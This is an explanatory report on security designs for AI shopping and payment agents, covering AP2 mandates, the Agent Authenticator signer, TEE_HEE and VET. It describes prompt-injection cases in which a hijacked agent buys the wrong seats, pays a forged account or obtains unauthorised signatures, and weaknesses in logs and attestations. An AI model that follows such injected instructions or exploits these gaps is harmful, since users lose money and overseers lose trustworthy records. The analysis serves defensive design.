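Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for the current version, 0.2, promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" from everyone involved in a purchase.

AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The agent may draft a mandate but may not approve it for the user. The user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it. It could be a wallet app, a web browser or a separate part of the shopping app.

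Each purchase has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying. The Payment Mandate covers how the user pays, and goes to the credential provider (the wallet or other service that holds the user's payment details) and the merchant's payment processor. If the user is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
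2. The agent drafts both mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the user, confirms who the user is, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs them.
3. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
4. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with its own checkout and starts the payment.
5. The payment processor checks the Payment Mandate. It signs a receipt for the payment, and the merchant signs one for the checkout.

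A hash holds the two mandates together. Both contain the value

h = Hash( checkout signed by the merchant )

If the merchant raises the price after the user approves it, h changes and the mandates no longer match the checkout. For the same reason, a thief can't use the Payment Mandate for a different basket.

If the user wants the agent to buy something later, they approve a pair of open mandates instead. These contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price, a list of permitted merchants or a range of dates. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a pair of closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed versions and check that the purchase is within the limits. If their software doesn't recognise a limit, the check fails.

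| Document | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates (limits on a future purchase) | Not needed | User, or the agent's provider |
| Closed mandates (this purchase) | User, or the agent's provider | Agent |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to approve a mandate. In the first, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the credential's key. In the second, the agent's provider asks the user for consent and then signs with its own key, which is why the provider appears in the table. The documentation calls the signing key the user's key in both cases.

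The second way is simpler because users don't need a credential before they start, but the only evidence of the user's consent then comes from the operator. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key out of the agent's reach, which protects the user from a hijacked agent but not from a provider that signs without asking.

### Two bad seats

In the documentation's example, a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. Suppose the agent drafts an open mandate for two tickets from a named seller at up to $1,000, and the user approves it with a fingerprint. The agent then buys two seats in the back row for $990.

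Every check passes. The record proves that the user's side approved the limits and that the agent's key signed for these seats. The user asked to be near the stage, but the limits didn't include that request, so nothing in the mandates contradicts the purchase. The user can truthfully say they didn't want these seats, but will have trouble proving it.

A better mandate would have listed the acceptable seats. But the agent drafts the mandate, so whatever led it to choose badly, whether a simple misunderstanding or a prompt injection on a ticket seller's page, could also lead it to set loose limits. The only safeguard is for the user to read the draft carefully before approving it. In the dispute over 8,400 euros, a mandate that named the real supplier as the only permitted payee would have helped the bookkeeper, unless the agent had already read the false bank details when it drafted the mandate.

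An older version of AP2 let the merchant decide whether to bring the user back to choose between seats, and a merchant may prefer a quick sale to a satisfied customer. That version also had the user sign a plain-language description of the request. The description would have preserved the words "close to the main stage" for a later dispute, though software would have had difficulty enforcing them.

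AP2 does better when the agent breaks a limit. If the tickets had cost $1,200, anyone could compare the open and closed mandates and see that the merchant and the credential provider should have refused the sale. This improves on an ordinary card payment, which records no such limit. The documentation's section on security threats claims that the limits cap the damage when an agent chooses badly, which is more modest than the promise of proven intent. The user in the example can lose no more than $1,000.

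If the user was present and approved the back-row seats by mistake, the merchant has a signed mandate that lists those seats. The older version treats this mandate as the main evidence. It shows that the user had a chance to notice the error, and a signature probably can't prove intent more directly than that.

The hardest case for AP2 is a user who denies having approved anything. If the user's own credential made the signature, they have to argue that someone else used their device, and the older version of AP2 uses login records, not the mandate, to settle such claims. If the provider's key made the signature, the user can say that the provider never asked them, and the mandate would look the same whether or not it had.

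AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a fully checked set of mandates and receipts as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". This goes too far, because the signatures cover only what the trusted surface signed, and we must trust that surface to have shown the user the same thing. The specification treats dispute handling as out of scope. The older version suggested how liability might fall, but only as a guide, since each payment network and the law have their own rules.

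### Visa, FIDO and the card networks

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly authenticates the agent to the merchant's server, so its purpose is closer to Web Bot Auth's than to an AP2 mandate's. A merchant could reasonably want both agent authentication and a mandate, since knowing that an agent is genuine doesn't show what its user allowed it to buy. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies are trying to make their systems work together.

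The FIDO Alliance is trying to cover both matters with common standards. In April it announced a working group on agent authentication, along with work on agent payments that starts from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* says one aim is to let a service confirm that an agent is acting for a specific user within defined limits, which Web Bot Auth explicitly leaves out. FIDO also wants agents to be able to sign in for people without holding their raw credentials, which would have left less for the Nx thieves to steal.

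These are still plans. In September 2026 FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* that who or what is behind an agent's transaction remains unresolved.

Even a good mandate is useful only if the people deciding a dispute can see it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework that would give them access to this information. AP2 has no automatic way to retrieve a Checkout Mandate, so for now a bank may have to decide a complaint about the concert tickets without seeing what the user signed.

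### One identity for the software or one for each copy

Web Bot Auth identifies an operator's address, and an AP2 agent has a key specified in the user's mandate. Neither settles what "the agent" is when an operator runs thousands of copies of the same program. The working group that maintains OAuth and the WIMSE working group, which works on identities for running software, discussed this in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the discussion concerned OAuth's client identifiers, which programs use when they ask for access. People have not always been precise about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or one running instance of it.

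Suppose 10,000 copies of a ticket-buying agent are running and a malicious web page hijacks one of them. If all the copies share an identifier, a ticket seller can only block all of them or none, and it can't tell from its records which copy placed a bad order. If each copy has its own identifier, the seller can block the hijacked one and trace its other orders. An agent may also start a subagent to do part of a task, and the seller then has to decide whether it needs to know about the parent, the child or both.

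Flanagan doubts that every service needs all of this information. Knowing which software made a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. She also worries that detailed identifiers would let companies track the people behind the agents.

NIST's position in 2026 is that agents need "a strong identity foundation", a phrase from the title of a post on its cybersecurity blog, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026). Either kind of identifier could be part of that foundation.

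The AAuth draft gives each agent its own signing key instead of using one key for a whole company. A website could then link all the requests one agent signed and separate them from those of other customers' agents. Separate keys would help an honest operator find the copy that misbehaved, but they would do much less against a dishonest operator, which could misbehave through a new agent or, unless something kept the keys out of its reach, sign as any existing one.

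If an agent can read its own separate key, that key is as exposed as the credentials that Shai-Hulud took. The agent key in AP2 has the same weakness. AP2's documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, but presents this as only one way to build the system.

That choice can determine whether an agent is able to use one approval for two purchases. Under AP2, an agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* places this duty on the shopping agent, which AP2 otherwise treats as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may refuse a second purchase, but AP2 does not require them to. If none of them does, the user's protection against paying for four concert tickets depends on whether the agent can access its own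 key.

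## The Agent Authenticator: a signer outside the model's reach

AP2 suggests keeping the agent's key away from the agent but doesn't require it. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, makes this separation its central rule. A background program, the signer, keeps the keys in secure hardware and runs with different privileges from the agent. The agent can ask for a signature, but the signer can refuse. Nobody has built the full design yet, but two researchers at Huawei have tested a related prototype.

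### Why passkeys resist phishing

The design borrows its main idea from passkeys. A passkey is a key pair that a phone, laptop or USB security key creates for one website, usually to replace a password. The W3C standard *Web Authentication* (2026) defines how passkeys work. When someone signs in, the website sends a random number called a challenge. The browser adds the website's address, and the device signs the result after the person touches it, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. The website checks the signature with the public key it stored when the person registered.

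A criminal can copy a bank's sign-in page and put it at a similar address. A customer who doesn't notice may type in a password and even a one-time code, which the criminal can pass on to the real bank. A passkey won't work on the copied page because the device has no key for that address. The customer can't override this by mistake, since the browser supplies the address. NIST's authentication guidelines define phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person signing in.

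This would suit an agent, because an agent may follow a web page's instructions to log in somewhere else. But an agent can't use an ordinary passkey, because it needs a gesture from a person for every signature. Ganesan keeps the rule about the address and replaces most of the gestures with a mandate that a person signs once.

### Four keys, and a destination the model cannot name

| Key | Where it sits | Purpose | Lifetime |
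|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's passkey device | Signs mandates and approvals of single actions | Long |
| Identity key | The signer's secure hardware | Identifies the signer | As long as the device or cloud environment lasts |
| Agent credential key | The signer's secure hardware, with one key for each agent at each service | Signs the agent's requests | On a laptop, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, one task |
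| Evidence key | The signer's secure hardware, apart from the credential keys | Signs records of what the signer did | Short, with regular replacement |

The model's process can't read any of these keys. Each credential key works for only one service, so an agent's key for a code-hosting site is useless at a bank.

Ganesan recommends an approver key that never leaves one device. But many people use passkeys that sync between their phone and laptop, and NIST classifies the keys of such passkeys as inherently exportable. Someone who obtained a copy of such a key could sign mandates in the owner's name.

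The runtime, which controls the agent's network connections, gives the signer the address of the website a signature is for. It reads the address from the live encrypted connection, as a browser does. A prompt injection can still send the agent to a fake bank website, but the signer has no key for that address, and the real bank would reject a signature made for any address but its own.

This works only if the agent can't tamper with the runtime. Ganesan requires the signer to run outside the agent's user account or sandbox but sets no such rule for the runtime. On a laptop, the runtime often runs under the developer's account, as does everything else, including any malware.

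Services also need evidence of how well a signer protects its keys, but each hardware maker reports this in its own format. The design translates these reports into four assurance levels. At AL0 the keys are held in ordinary software. At AL1 they are in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only the identity that a cloud provider gives to a running program. At AL2 a dedicated security chip, such as a TPM (trusted platform module), protects the keys but not the software on the machine. At AL3 the keys are in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, and the hardware measures the runtime. A service can then require AL2 for publishing a package, for example, regardless of who made the chip.

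### One payment order from request to receipt

Suppose the operator and the bank in the dispute over 8,400 euros had both adopted this design. Before the agent could pay anything, the signer would create a key pair for that agent at that bank and send the bank an attestation. The bookkeeper would read a draft mandate in plain language and sign its hash with a passkey. The mandate might allow payments of up to 10,000 euros from one account until the end of March and require fresh approval for anything over 5,000. It would also specify the agent's key, the signer, the lowest acceptable assurance level and whether the agent may delegate. Any agent it delegated work to would get a mandate no broader than the original.

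The bank would store the agent's public key under the bookkeeper's account but separately from the bookkeeper's own login. The bank could then distinguish the agent's payments from the bookkeeper's, whereas GitHub could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in Invariant Labs' demonstration. It could also cancel the agent's access without locking out the bookkeeper.

A payment order goes through these steps:

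1. The agent asks to pay 8,400 euros into a certain account. The runtime connects to the bank, reads the bank's address from the connection and collects a challenge that the bank will accept only once.
2. The signer checks the mandate. It refuses if the mandate doesn't cover this bank and this action, if the mandate has expired, or if the machine no longer meets the required assurance level.
3. The signer fills in a structure called AgentData. This holds the bank's identifier and address, the challenge, the credential's identifier, the hash of the mandate, the assurance level, a counter that rises with every signature, and the action. It also holds two flags. One, mb, means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other, ha, means that a human approved this particular action.
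4. Because the order is for more than 5,000 euros, the signer sends a summary to the bookkeeper's phone. If the bookkeeper approves, their passkey signs the hash of the AgentData. Nobody can reuse this approval for another order, which would have a different hash. Ganesan calls this a step-up, and it works the same way whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre.
5. The signer signs the AgentData with the agent's credential key, and the runtime sends everything to the bank.

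For an order of 3,000 euros the signer would skip the fourth step and leave the ha flag unset.

The bank then makes its own checks, in this order:

| The bank checks that | A failure points to |
|---|---|
| The credential exists and nobody has revoked it | An agent that has lost its access |
| The identifier and address are its own | A signature made for another site |
| The challenge is fresh and unused | An old request that someone sent again |
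| The signature is valid | An altered or forged request |
| The counter has gone up | A copied key |
| The mandate's hash matches the registered one, and the mandate is still in force | A different or expired mandate |
| The mandate permits the action | An agent exceeding its authority |
| The assurance level satisfies the mandate and the bank's own policy | Keys with too little protection |
| A valid human approval covers this AgentData, if the action needs one | A missing or borrowed approval |

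If the order passes, the bank issues a short-lived access token and ties it to the agent's key with DPoP. The bank can check the two flags itself because it has the mandate and the approver's public key. A faulty or dishonest signer therefore can't give the agent more authority than the bookkeeper signed for.

The counter is weaker evidence of a copied key than the table implies. W3C uses a similar counter for passkeys and warns that a wrong value may mean a copied key, a malfunction or requests that arrived out of order. Even when a key has been copied, the counter doesn't show whether the original or the copy made the current signature. Ganesan would have the bank revoke the credential whenever the counter fails to rise, so an agent that sends several requests at once could easily have its credential revoked by accident.

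The human approval also has a weakness, because a passkey device receives only a hash and can't display the order it signs for. Other software has to show the bookkeeper the order, and in this design the signer supplies the summary. The approval proves which AgentData the passkey signed, but not that the summary on the phone matched it. An approval app could fix this by writing the summary itself from the AgentData.

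Ganesan also doesn't specify which website the approver's passkey is registered with. A passkey works only for the site that registered it, so each service would have to either run the approval under its own name or accept a passkey registered elsewhere, perhaps with the company's login provider.

### The signer's records

Every request that needs a credential passes through the signer, so it can keep a record without monitoring the rest of the machine. Whenever it signs or refuses a request, it records the agent, the person whose mandate applied, the action, the target and its decision. The refusals could help an investigator. For example, if the signer had refused three payments to unfamiliar accounts just before the 8,400-euro order, this would suggest someone had hijacked the agent.

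An entry marked "allowed" shows only that the signer signed the order, not that the bank paid it. The entries also don't include what the agent had read, so an investigator would have to find the email with the false bank details elsewhere.

The signer signs each entry with the evidence key and links the entries in a hash chain, much as Keita and Homan do. It sends the newest link, called the chain head, off the machine in two ways. It includes the current head in each signed request to a service, and it periodically registers a head with a transparency log, an append-only record that returns a receipt for each statement and makes later deletions detectable.

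If the operator later deletes an entry, the new chain no longer matches the heads that the bank and the log already hold. This doesn't protect entries written since the last head left the machine. The bank's copy of a head is good evidence only if a signature covers it, and Ganesan's list of AgentData fields doesn't include the chain head.

An administrator can stop the signer, but not secretly, because the signer issues a signed heartbeat at regular intervals and an interruption leaves a gap in the sequence. The gap shows that recording stopped, but not what happened in the meantime.

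Some actions, such as editing a local file, need no credential and never reach the signer. The runtime can report these actions to the signer, which labels them as reported by the runtime. The label matters because, as Dai and colleagues showed, a hash chain still verifies when the runtime has written false entries into it.

### What a hijacked agent can still get signed

A hijacked agent can still request signatures from the signer. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

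*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) measured how often this succeeds. The study connected agents through MCP to a keystore, a device that signs on request and never releases its keys, though most of the tests used a software stand-in. In 18 of 108 trials with the key protected in this way but all other checks switched off, text hidden in the agent's reading material led it to obtain a valid signature on a document the user hadn't asked for.

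The researchers had told the three models to follow every instruction they encountered, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use. They excluded a fourth model, which followed the hidden text in only 1 of 48 trials. But the hardware signed when a model obeyed. The paper's headline result, a fall from 18.1% to none of 144 trials, also includes 36 trials in which the agent tried to read a key from an ordinary file. Hardware prevents that without any further checks.

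The prototype's other checks start before the agent reads anything from outside. The prototype locks the user's exact words for the session, so nothing the agent reads later can change them. If the user already knows what the agent should sign, trusted software registers the hash of that document, and the prototype refuses to sign anything else. With the hash registered, all 108 attempts to get an unauthorised signature failed. With the checks on, the models completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted.

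A user who has reviewed a software patch can register its hash, but a user who asks the agent to find and fix a bug can't, because the patch doesn't exist yet. In such cases, the prototype has a separate language model compare each request with the user's words. This model caught all 60 attempts to substitute a file with an unrelated name, but none of the 60 attempts in which the substitute had a plausible name.

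Sambrook and Sovio therefore rely on a person to approve anything without a registered hash. No attack succeeded in their trials of this rule, but no person took part. Requests for approval timed out in the attack trials, and the test program approved them automatically in the harmless ones. So the results show that the prototype stops and asks for approval, but not that a person would notice anything wrong.

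The researchers suggest doing the same for payments, by committing to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This would have protected the bookkeeper if the company already had the supplier's account number on file. If the number appeared only in the invoice, the bookkeeper would have had no account to commit to beforehand.

Recording the user's words before anything can influence the agent could also help in disputes about intent. The prototype doesn't yet provide that evidence, because its audit log has no hash chain or signatures to reveal later changes.

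Ganesan's design relies on the mandate and has no such commitment to the user's words or to a document. Ganesan acknowledges that a hijacked agent can misuse any service the mandate permits. If the bookkeeper's mandate had not required approval for large payments, the order for 8,400 euros would have passed every check, with a valid signature and the mb flag set.

The record would then show that the agent made the request and the signer approved it. A signature from an agent-held key can't show even this, because anyone with a copy of the key could have made it. The record would also prove that the bookkeeper had authorised payments of this kind, but the bookkeeper could truthfully deny having seen the account number, because the mandate didn't contain it.

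If the mandate did require approval, the bookkeeper would see the account number on their phone. They might well approve the payment, particularly if the number matched a forged invoice in front of them. They could not then credibly deny approving it, even though the criminal had deceived both them and the agent. In this case the approval protects the bank and the operator more than it protects the bookkeeper.

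This kind of approval satisfies what NIST calls authentication intent, which requires the user to respond explicitly to each request so that malware can't easily use a key unnoticed. Authentication intent is a much weaker condition than intent non-repudiation. W3C defines user consent as including "reading and understanding prompts", and a fingerprint can't prove that the user did either. It may not even prove who approved the request, because several people can enrol their fingerprints on one device.

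People who receive many prompts also tend to stop reading them. Ganesan tries to reduce this approval fatigue by prompting people only for actions that the mandate lists, but says user studies are needed to determine whether they review the prompts carefully.

Ganesan reports no speed measurements either, and the Huawei prototype suggests that speed could be a problem. A signature took about a third of a second on the one physical TPM that Sambrook and Sovio tested. When 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because the agents' five-minute sessions expired while they waited. A laptop running one agent would probably be fast enough, but the Agent Authenticator needs a signature for every call that uses a credential, and developers increasingly run several agents at once.

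Ganesan's security analysis is also informal. Ganesan judges from incident reports that the design would have blocked the Nx theft and Shai-Hulud and contained the damage in the GitHub demonstration. The protocol has not yet been formally checked.

### Who could frame the agent

Suppose the bookkeeper accuses the operator of sending the order itself and blaming the agent. The signer is supposed to sign only for processes it launched. The security chip can't check this, because it can't identify which program is requesting a signature, and most desktop operating systems can't prove it either. The signer therefore has to trace how each process started, using ordinary software that an administrator can defeat.

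An administrator could therefore get a valid signature on an order that the agent never requested, and the record would attribute the order to the agent. The bank's checks would still limit the damage. The administrator couldn't exceed the mandate or forge the bookkeeper's approval, so the false order would have to be one that the agent could have sent without asking anyone. The transparency log wouldn't expose it, because the log preserves entries whether or not they are true.

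Ganesan puts attacks by an administrator of the developer's machine out of scope, along with physical attacks on the hardware and a compromised login provider. That boundary makes sense for a developer who wants protection from malware and has no reason to attack their own laptop. It's much less useful when a customer accuses the company that runs the machine, because it leaves out attacks by the company's own administrators.

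*InterSAGE* has the same difficulty. Its registry signs an identity card that ties the agent's key to a developer, a code package, an operator and a deployment, so an investigator at least knows whom to question. If the agent's side claims that someone compromised the signing kernel, *InterSAGE* proposes to judge the claim partly by how the kernel stored the key. The claim is fairly plausible if only file permissions protected the key, and less so if it was in a TEE. But the security analysis assumes that the kernel "never signs payloads without authorization", which is what the bookkeeper disputes. The paper sets out an architecture and offers no formal proofs or attack tests.

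The two designs also differ in which key signs the records. In *InterSAGE*, the agent uses one key to sign both its dealings with other agents and the log of its actions, so a thief who extracted that key could forge either. Ganesan's design signs records with a separate evidence key, so a thief who has only a credential key can't forge matching records. This separation doesn't protect against a dishonest administrator, because the same signer uses both keys.

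In a data centre, AL3 offers better protection. The hardware releases the agent's keys only if the environment's measurement matches the expected one, so staff who altered the software would lose access to them. But the operator chooses that software, and could choose a signer that sends its own orders. The assurance level would still be AL3, because it describes how the hardware protects the keys, not what the signer does with them. AL3 also doesn't show which model was running. Other systems, such as Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail, try to establish that.

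Ganesan would send services only the level, partly because the full hardware report could let them track a device across services. This protects privacy but gives the bank less evidence against the operator. The bank would need at least the measurement itself to reject the bookkeeper's accusation.

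## TEE_HEE and VET: proving that the host did not speak for the agent

If the bookkeeper accuses the operator of sending the false order, Ganesan's records help little, because the operator controls the machine that produced them. Operators of agents that have a public following or manage other people's money face the same suspicion, since they can profit by writing the agent's words themselves. TEE_HEE, a 2024 experiment, tried to rule this out by keeping the agent's passwords and wallet key from its own developers. VET, a December 2025 framework from Oxford researchers, instead attaches a proof to each of the agent's outputs.

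### Money that depended on who was posting

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in 2024 on Twitter (now X). It obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a cryptocurrency that its fans created peaked at a valuation of $1 billion. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes it as independently managing its account and wallet. But according to Nous Research, an AI company, people copied the model's replies and posted them by hand. The chatbot's followers had no way to check whether the posts matched the replies.

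*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers apparently posed as their own agents for financial gain, and others in which developers allegedly altered an agent's output to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments. The evidence is a handful of posts on X, so some of the accusations may be false, but an honest developer would have had trouble disproving them.

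Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying agents that hold their own keys, and found that trust was the main reason to deploy them. One developer said people trust such an agent with money because its private keys are "held by agents, not humans", so nobody can sell off its holdings. That is a good reason only if no human has the key.

### How TEE_HEE's developers locked themselves out

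Nous Research built TEE_HEE with Teleport, a project of the Ethereum blockchain research organisation Flashbots. The agent went live on X on 29 October 2024. It ran in a virtual machine with no administrator login, on hardware with Intel TDX, which turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE.

The wallet was the easy part. The program generated the wallet's private key inside the TEE and never sent it out. The X account was harder, because people had created it and knew its password, and nobody can prove that they have forgotten a password. So the program took the account over in stages:

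1. The developers gave the program the address and password of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had generated inside the TEE.
2. It logged in to X, changed that password in the same way, and linked the X account to the email address it now controlled. Otherwise the developers could have used the old address to reset the password.
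3. It removed any phone number and connected apps and ended all open sessions, since any of these would have let the developers back in.
4. It obtained an OAuth token that let it read and post without a browser. From then on it posted every 30 minutes.

The TEE produced its attestation immediately after the password change. The attestation contained the measurement and the name of the X account, and the published code would include that name only after taking over the account. A reader who had checked the code and the measurement could conclude that only the program knew the password at that moment.

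This evidence is indirect, because readers have to infer who wrote a particular post from where the password is. X itself could presumably still post or delete things in the agent's name. Nous Research mentions a simpler method, in which the agent signs each post with its private key and readers ignore unsigned posts.

### What a reader had to check

Matching the measurement to the published source code took several steps, which Phala, the company behind the Dstack software that TEE_HEE ran on, explains in *truth of AI Agent*. The measurement covered the operating system and a configuration file that identified the agent's program by its hash. The file also contained API keys, so the developers couldn't publish it for readers to hash themselves.

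Phala got around this with a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that the hidden file had the hash given in the attestation and named the published program, without revealing the file's other settings. The operating system was also not yet fully reproducible. Outsiders could not rebuild it from source and be sure of getting the same hash, so they had to inspect the finished version for back doors. Verifying the agent's independence therefore took considerable skill, and even a skilled reader had to take some of it on trust.

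Phala also overstated what the attestation could prove. About half an hour after the announcement, someone launched a cryptocurrency called $TEE, which reached a paper value of $45 million. Phala wrote that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. The attestation could help show that the agent's program contained no code for launching a token, but not what the developers had done on their own computers. It therefore didn't support their denial of involvement, though the denial may well have been true.

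### Who could still influence or silence TEE_HEE

The language model ran outside the TEE. The agent sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and Nous Research openly relied on OpenRouter to run them faithfully. Anyone who could change the replies at OpenRouter or at the model's provider could have chosen the agent's words without changing the attestation.

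The proof also covered only the first seven days after launch. The program then printed the account's credentials to a log that the developers could read, so that they could recover the account or pass it to a new agent. After that, any post could have come from a person. The project's description, Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, lists this release among the security features and also requires the transfer of control to be technically irreversible. A recovery period is sensible for an experiment, but it is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

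The developers could also switch off the agent at any time, because it ran on a single machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes intelligence autonomy, which capable agents already largely have, from execution autonomy, which an agent lacks if an administrator can shut down its server. A wallet gives an agent neither kind of autonomy. Hu and colleagues add that a model provider can stop an agent instantly by banning the account that pays for it.

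X could also suspend the agent. An anonymous Ethereum user wrote in *Setting Your Pet Brick Free* that X suspended it for six days after someone complained. This is weak evidence, because the user was launching a rival token at the time. If the claim is accurate, the agent may have been silent for most of the only week in which its developers were locked out. A later, better-documented case came in October 2025, when X suspended Bankr, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency for its users, and restored it within hours, according to The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025).

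If someone fixed all of this and built an agent that no one could override, its developers could prove that they hadn't written a libellous post, but followers might find nobody else to hold responsible. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, call this an accountability gap, because responsibility is spread over designers, infrastructure providers and the people who finance the agent. Even if the agent had exclusive ownership of its key, the developers would still have chosen the model and written the code.

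### VET's malicious host

TEE_HEE protects a password and leaves readers to infer who wrote a post. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) instead requires evidence about how the agent produced each output. Its main adversary is the host, meaning whoever controls the machine and the agent's scaffolding, usually including the operator. The host could replace the model, tamper with inputs, or invent or withhold outputs. Grigor and colleagues assume that the host can't break standard cryptography, and that the model provider and other outside services behave as specified and don't collude with it.

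They define an agent as a model together with a set of permitted tools. At each step the model receives the transcript so far and produces some text, and it may also call tools. An execution trace records all of this:

τ = ( (y⁰, T⁰), (y¹, T¹), … , (yⁿ, Tⁿ) )

Here yʲ is the model's text at step j, and Tʲ lists the tool calls at that step, each with its input and result. An output m is authentic if it appears in a valid trace from an actual run, either as the model's text or as the input to a tool. The bookkeeper's payment order would be a tool input. The scheme is sound if, for any host with realistic computing power,

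Pr[ Verify(m, π) = 1 and m is not authentic ] ≤ negl(λ)

where π is the proof that the host supplies, λ is a security parameter (roughly, the length of the keys), and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ.

The host proves each model call and tool call separately, and the verifier checks every proof and then checks that the pieces fit together. To accept a false trace, the verifier must accept at least one forged piece. If a trace has k pieces and the host's chance of forging piece i is εᵢ, its chance of passing off a false trace is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ. This is tiny as long as every term is tiny, but one easily forged piece is enough to let a false trace through. For example, if the host can fake a price feed, the genuine model will base its decision on false prices.

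The verifier learns what to check from an Agent Identity Document (AID). The AID names the model, its web address and the permitted tools, and gives hashes of the code that builds each request and reads each reply. For each component, it specifies the kind of proof and the public key for checking it. The agent's identifier is the hash of the AID, so changing the model version, or even one line of the code that builds requests, makes it a different agent.

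An operator can choose a different kind of proof for each component:

| Kind of proof | Suitable for | Whom the relying party must trust | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE that runs the component | Models and tools on the host's own machines | The chip maker and the protected software | 1 to 1.3 times |
| TEE proxy that relays messages | Outside services that handle public data | The chip maker, the protected software and the service | About the same |
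| Web proof | Outside services that receive secrets | A notary and the service | 2 to 5 times |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the computation | Very small models and tools | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Repeated runs by a committee | Small programs that always give the same result | A majority of the committee | One full run for each member |

Zero-knowledge proofs would be the best choice if they were fast enough. A proof for a neural network with only 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds, and language models have billions. The TEE options are much faster, but they fail if someone extracts an attestation key, as TEE.fail did on fully updated TDX machines.

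### A witness to the web session

Most agents reach their model over the web, but a recording of the exchange doesn't prove that the model provider wrote the replies. TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, gives both ends of a connection the same session keys. A host that holds these keys could forge the provider's replies, and the recording would look genuine. aiAuthZ's shared secret has the same weakness.

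A web proof prevents this by dividing the host's end of the connection between the host and a notary:

1. The host and the notary open the connection to the model provider together. They use a technique called multi-party computation, which lets them work with session keys that neither of them holds in full.
2. The host sends the prompt and reads the reply. The notary can't read either of them and doesn't learn which server is at the other end.
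3. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which fixes the contents without revealing them.
4. The host shows the verifier the transcript but hides the API key and anything else it wants to keep secret.
5. The verifier checks the notary's signature and the server's identity, then checks that the request and reply match the code named in the AID.

The model provider doesn't have to change anything. The operator can no longer invent a reply unless the notary helps or someone has stolen the notary's signing key.

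The value of the proof therefore depends heavily on who runs the notary. The AID contains the notary's public key, but the verifier has to find out who holds the matching private key. Anyone can run TLSNotary, the software that Grigor and colleagues used, and they ran the notary themselves in two of their three test set-ups. That is fine for measuring speed, but the proof is worthless if the accused operator also runs the notary. Grigor and colleagues suggest using an independent public service, splitting the notary's role among several organisations, or putting the notary in a TEE.

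*Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead has the agent's side record the TLS session and then make a zero-knowledge proof about it. The proof keeps the session keys secret from the verifier, but the agent's side still has them. Without an independent witness to the connection, it's hard to see how the proof would rule out a server reply that the agent's side had written.

### How much time the proofs add

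Grigor and colleagues timed VET on ordinary Google Cloud machines with five models. Each message had a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte reply. The numbers in brackets show how each measured time compares with that of a direct call.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05×) | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
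| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09×) | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02×) | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00×) | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18×) | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

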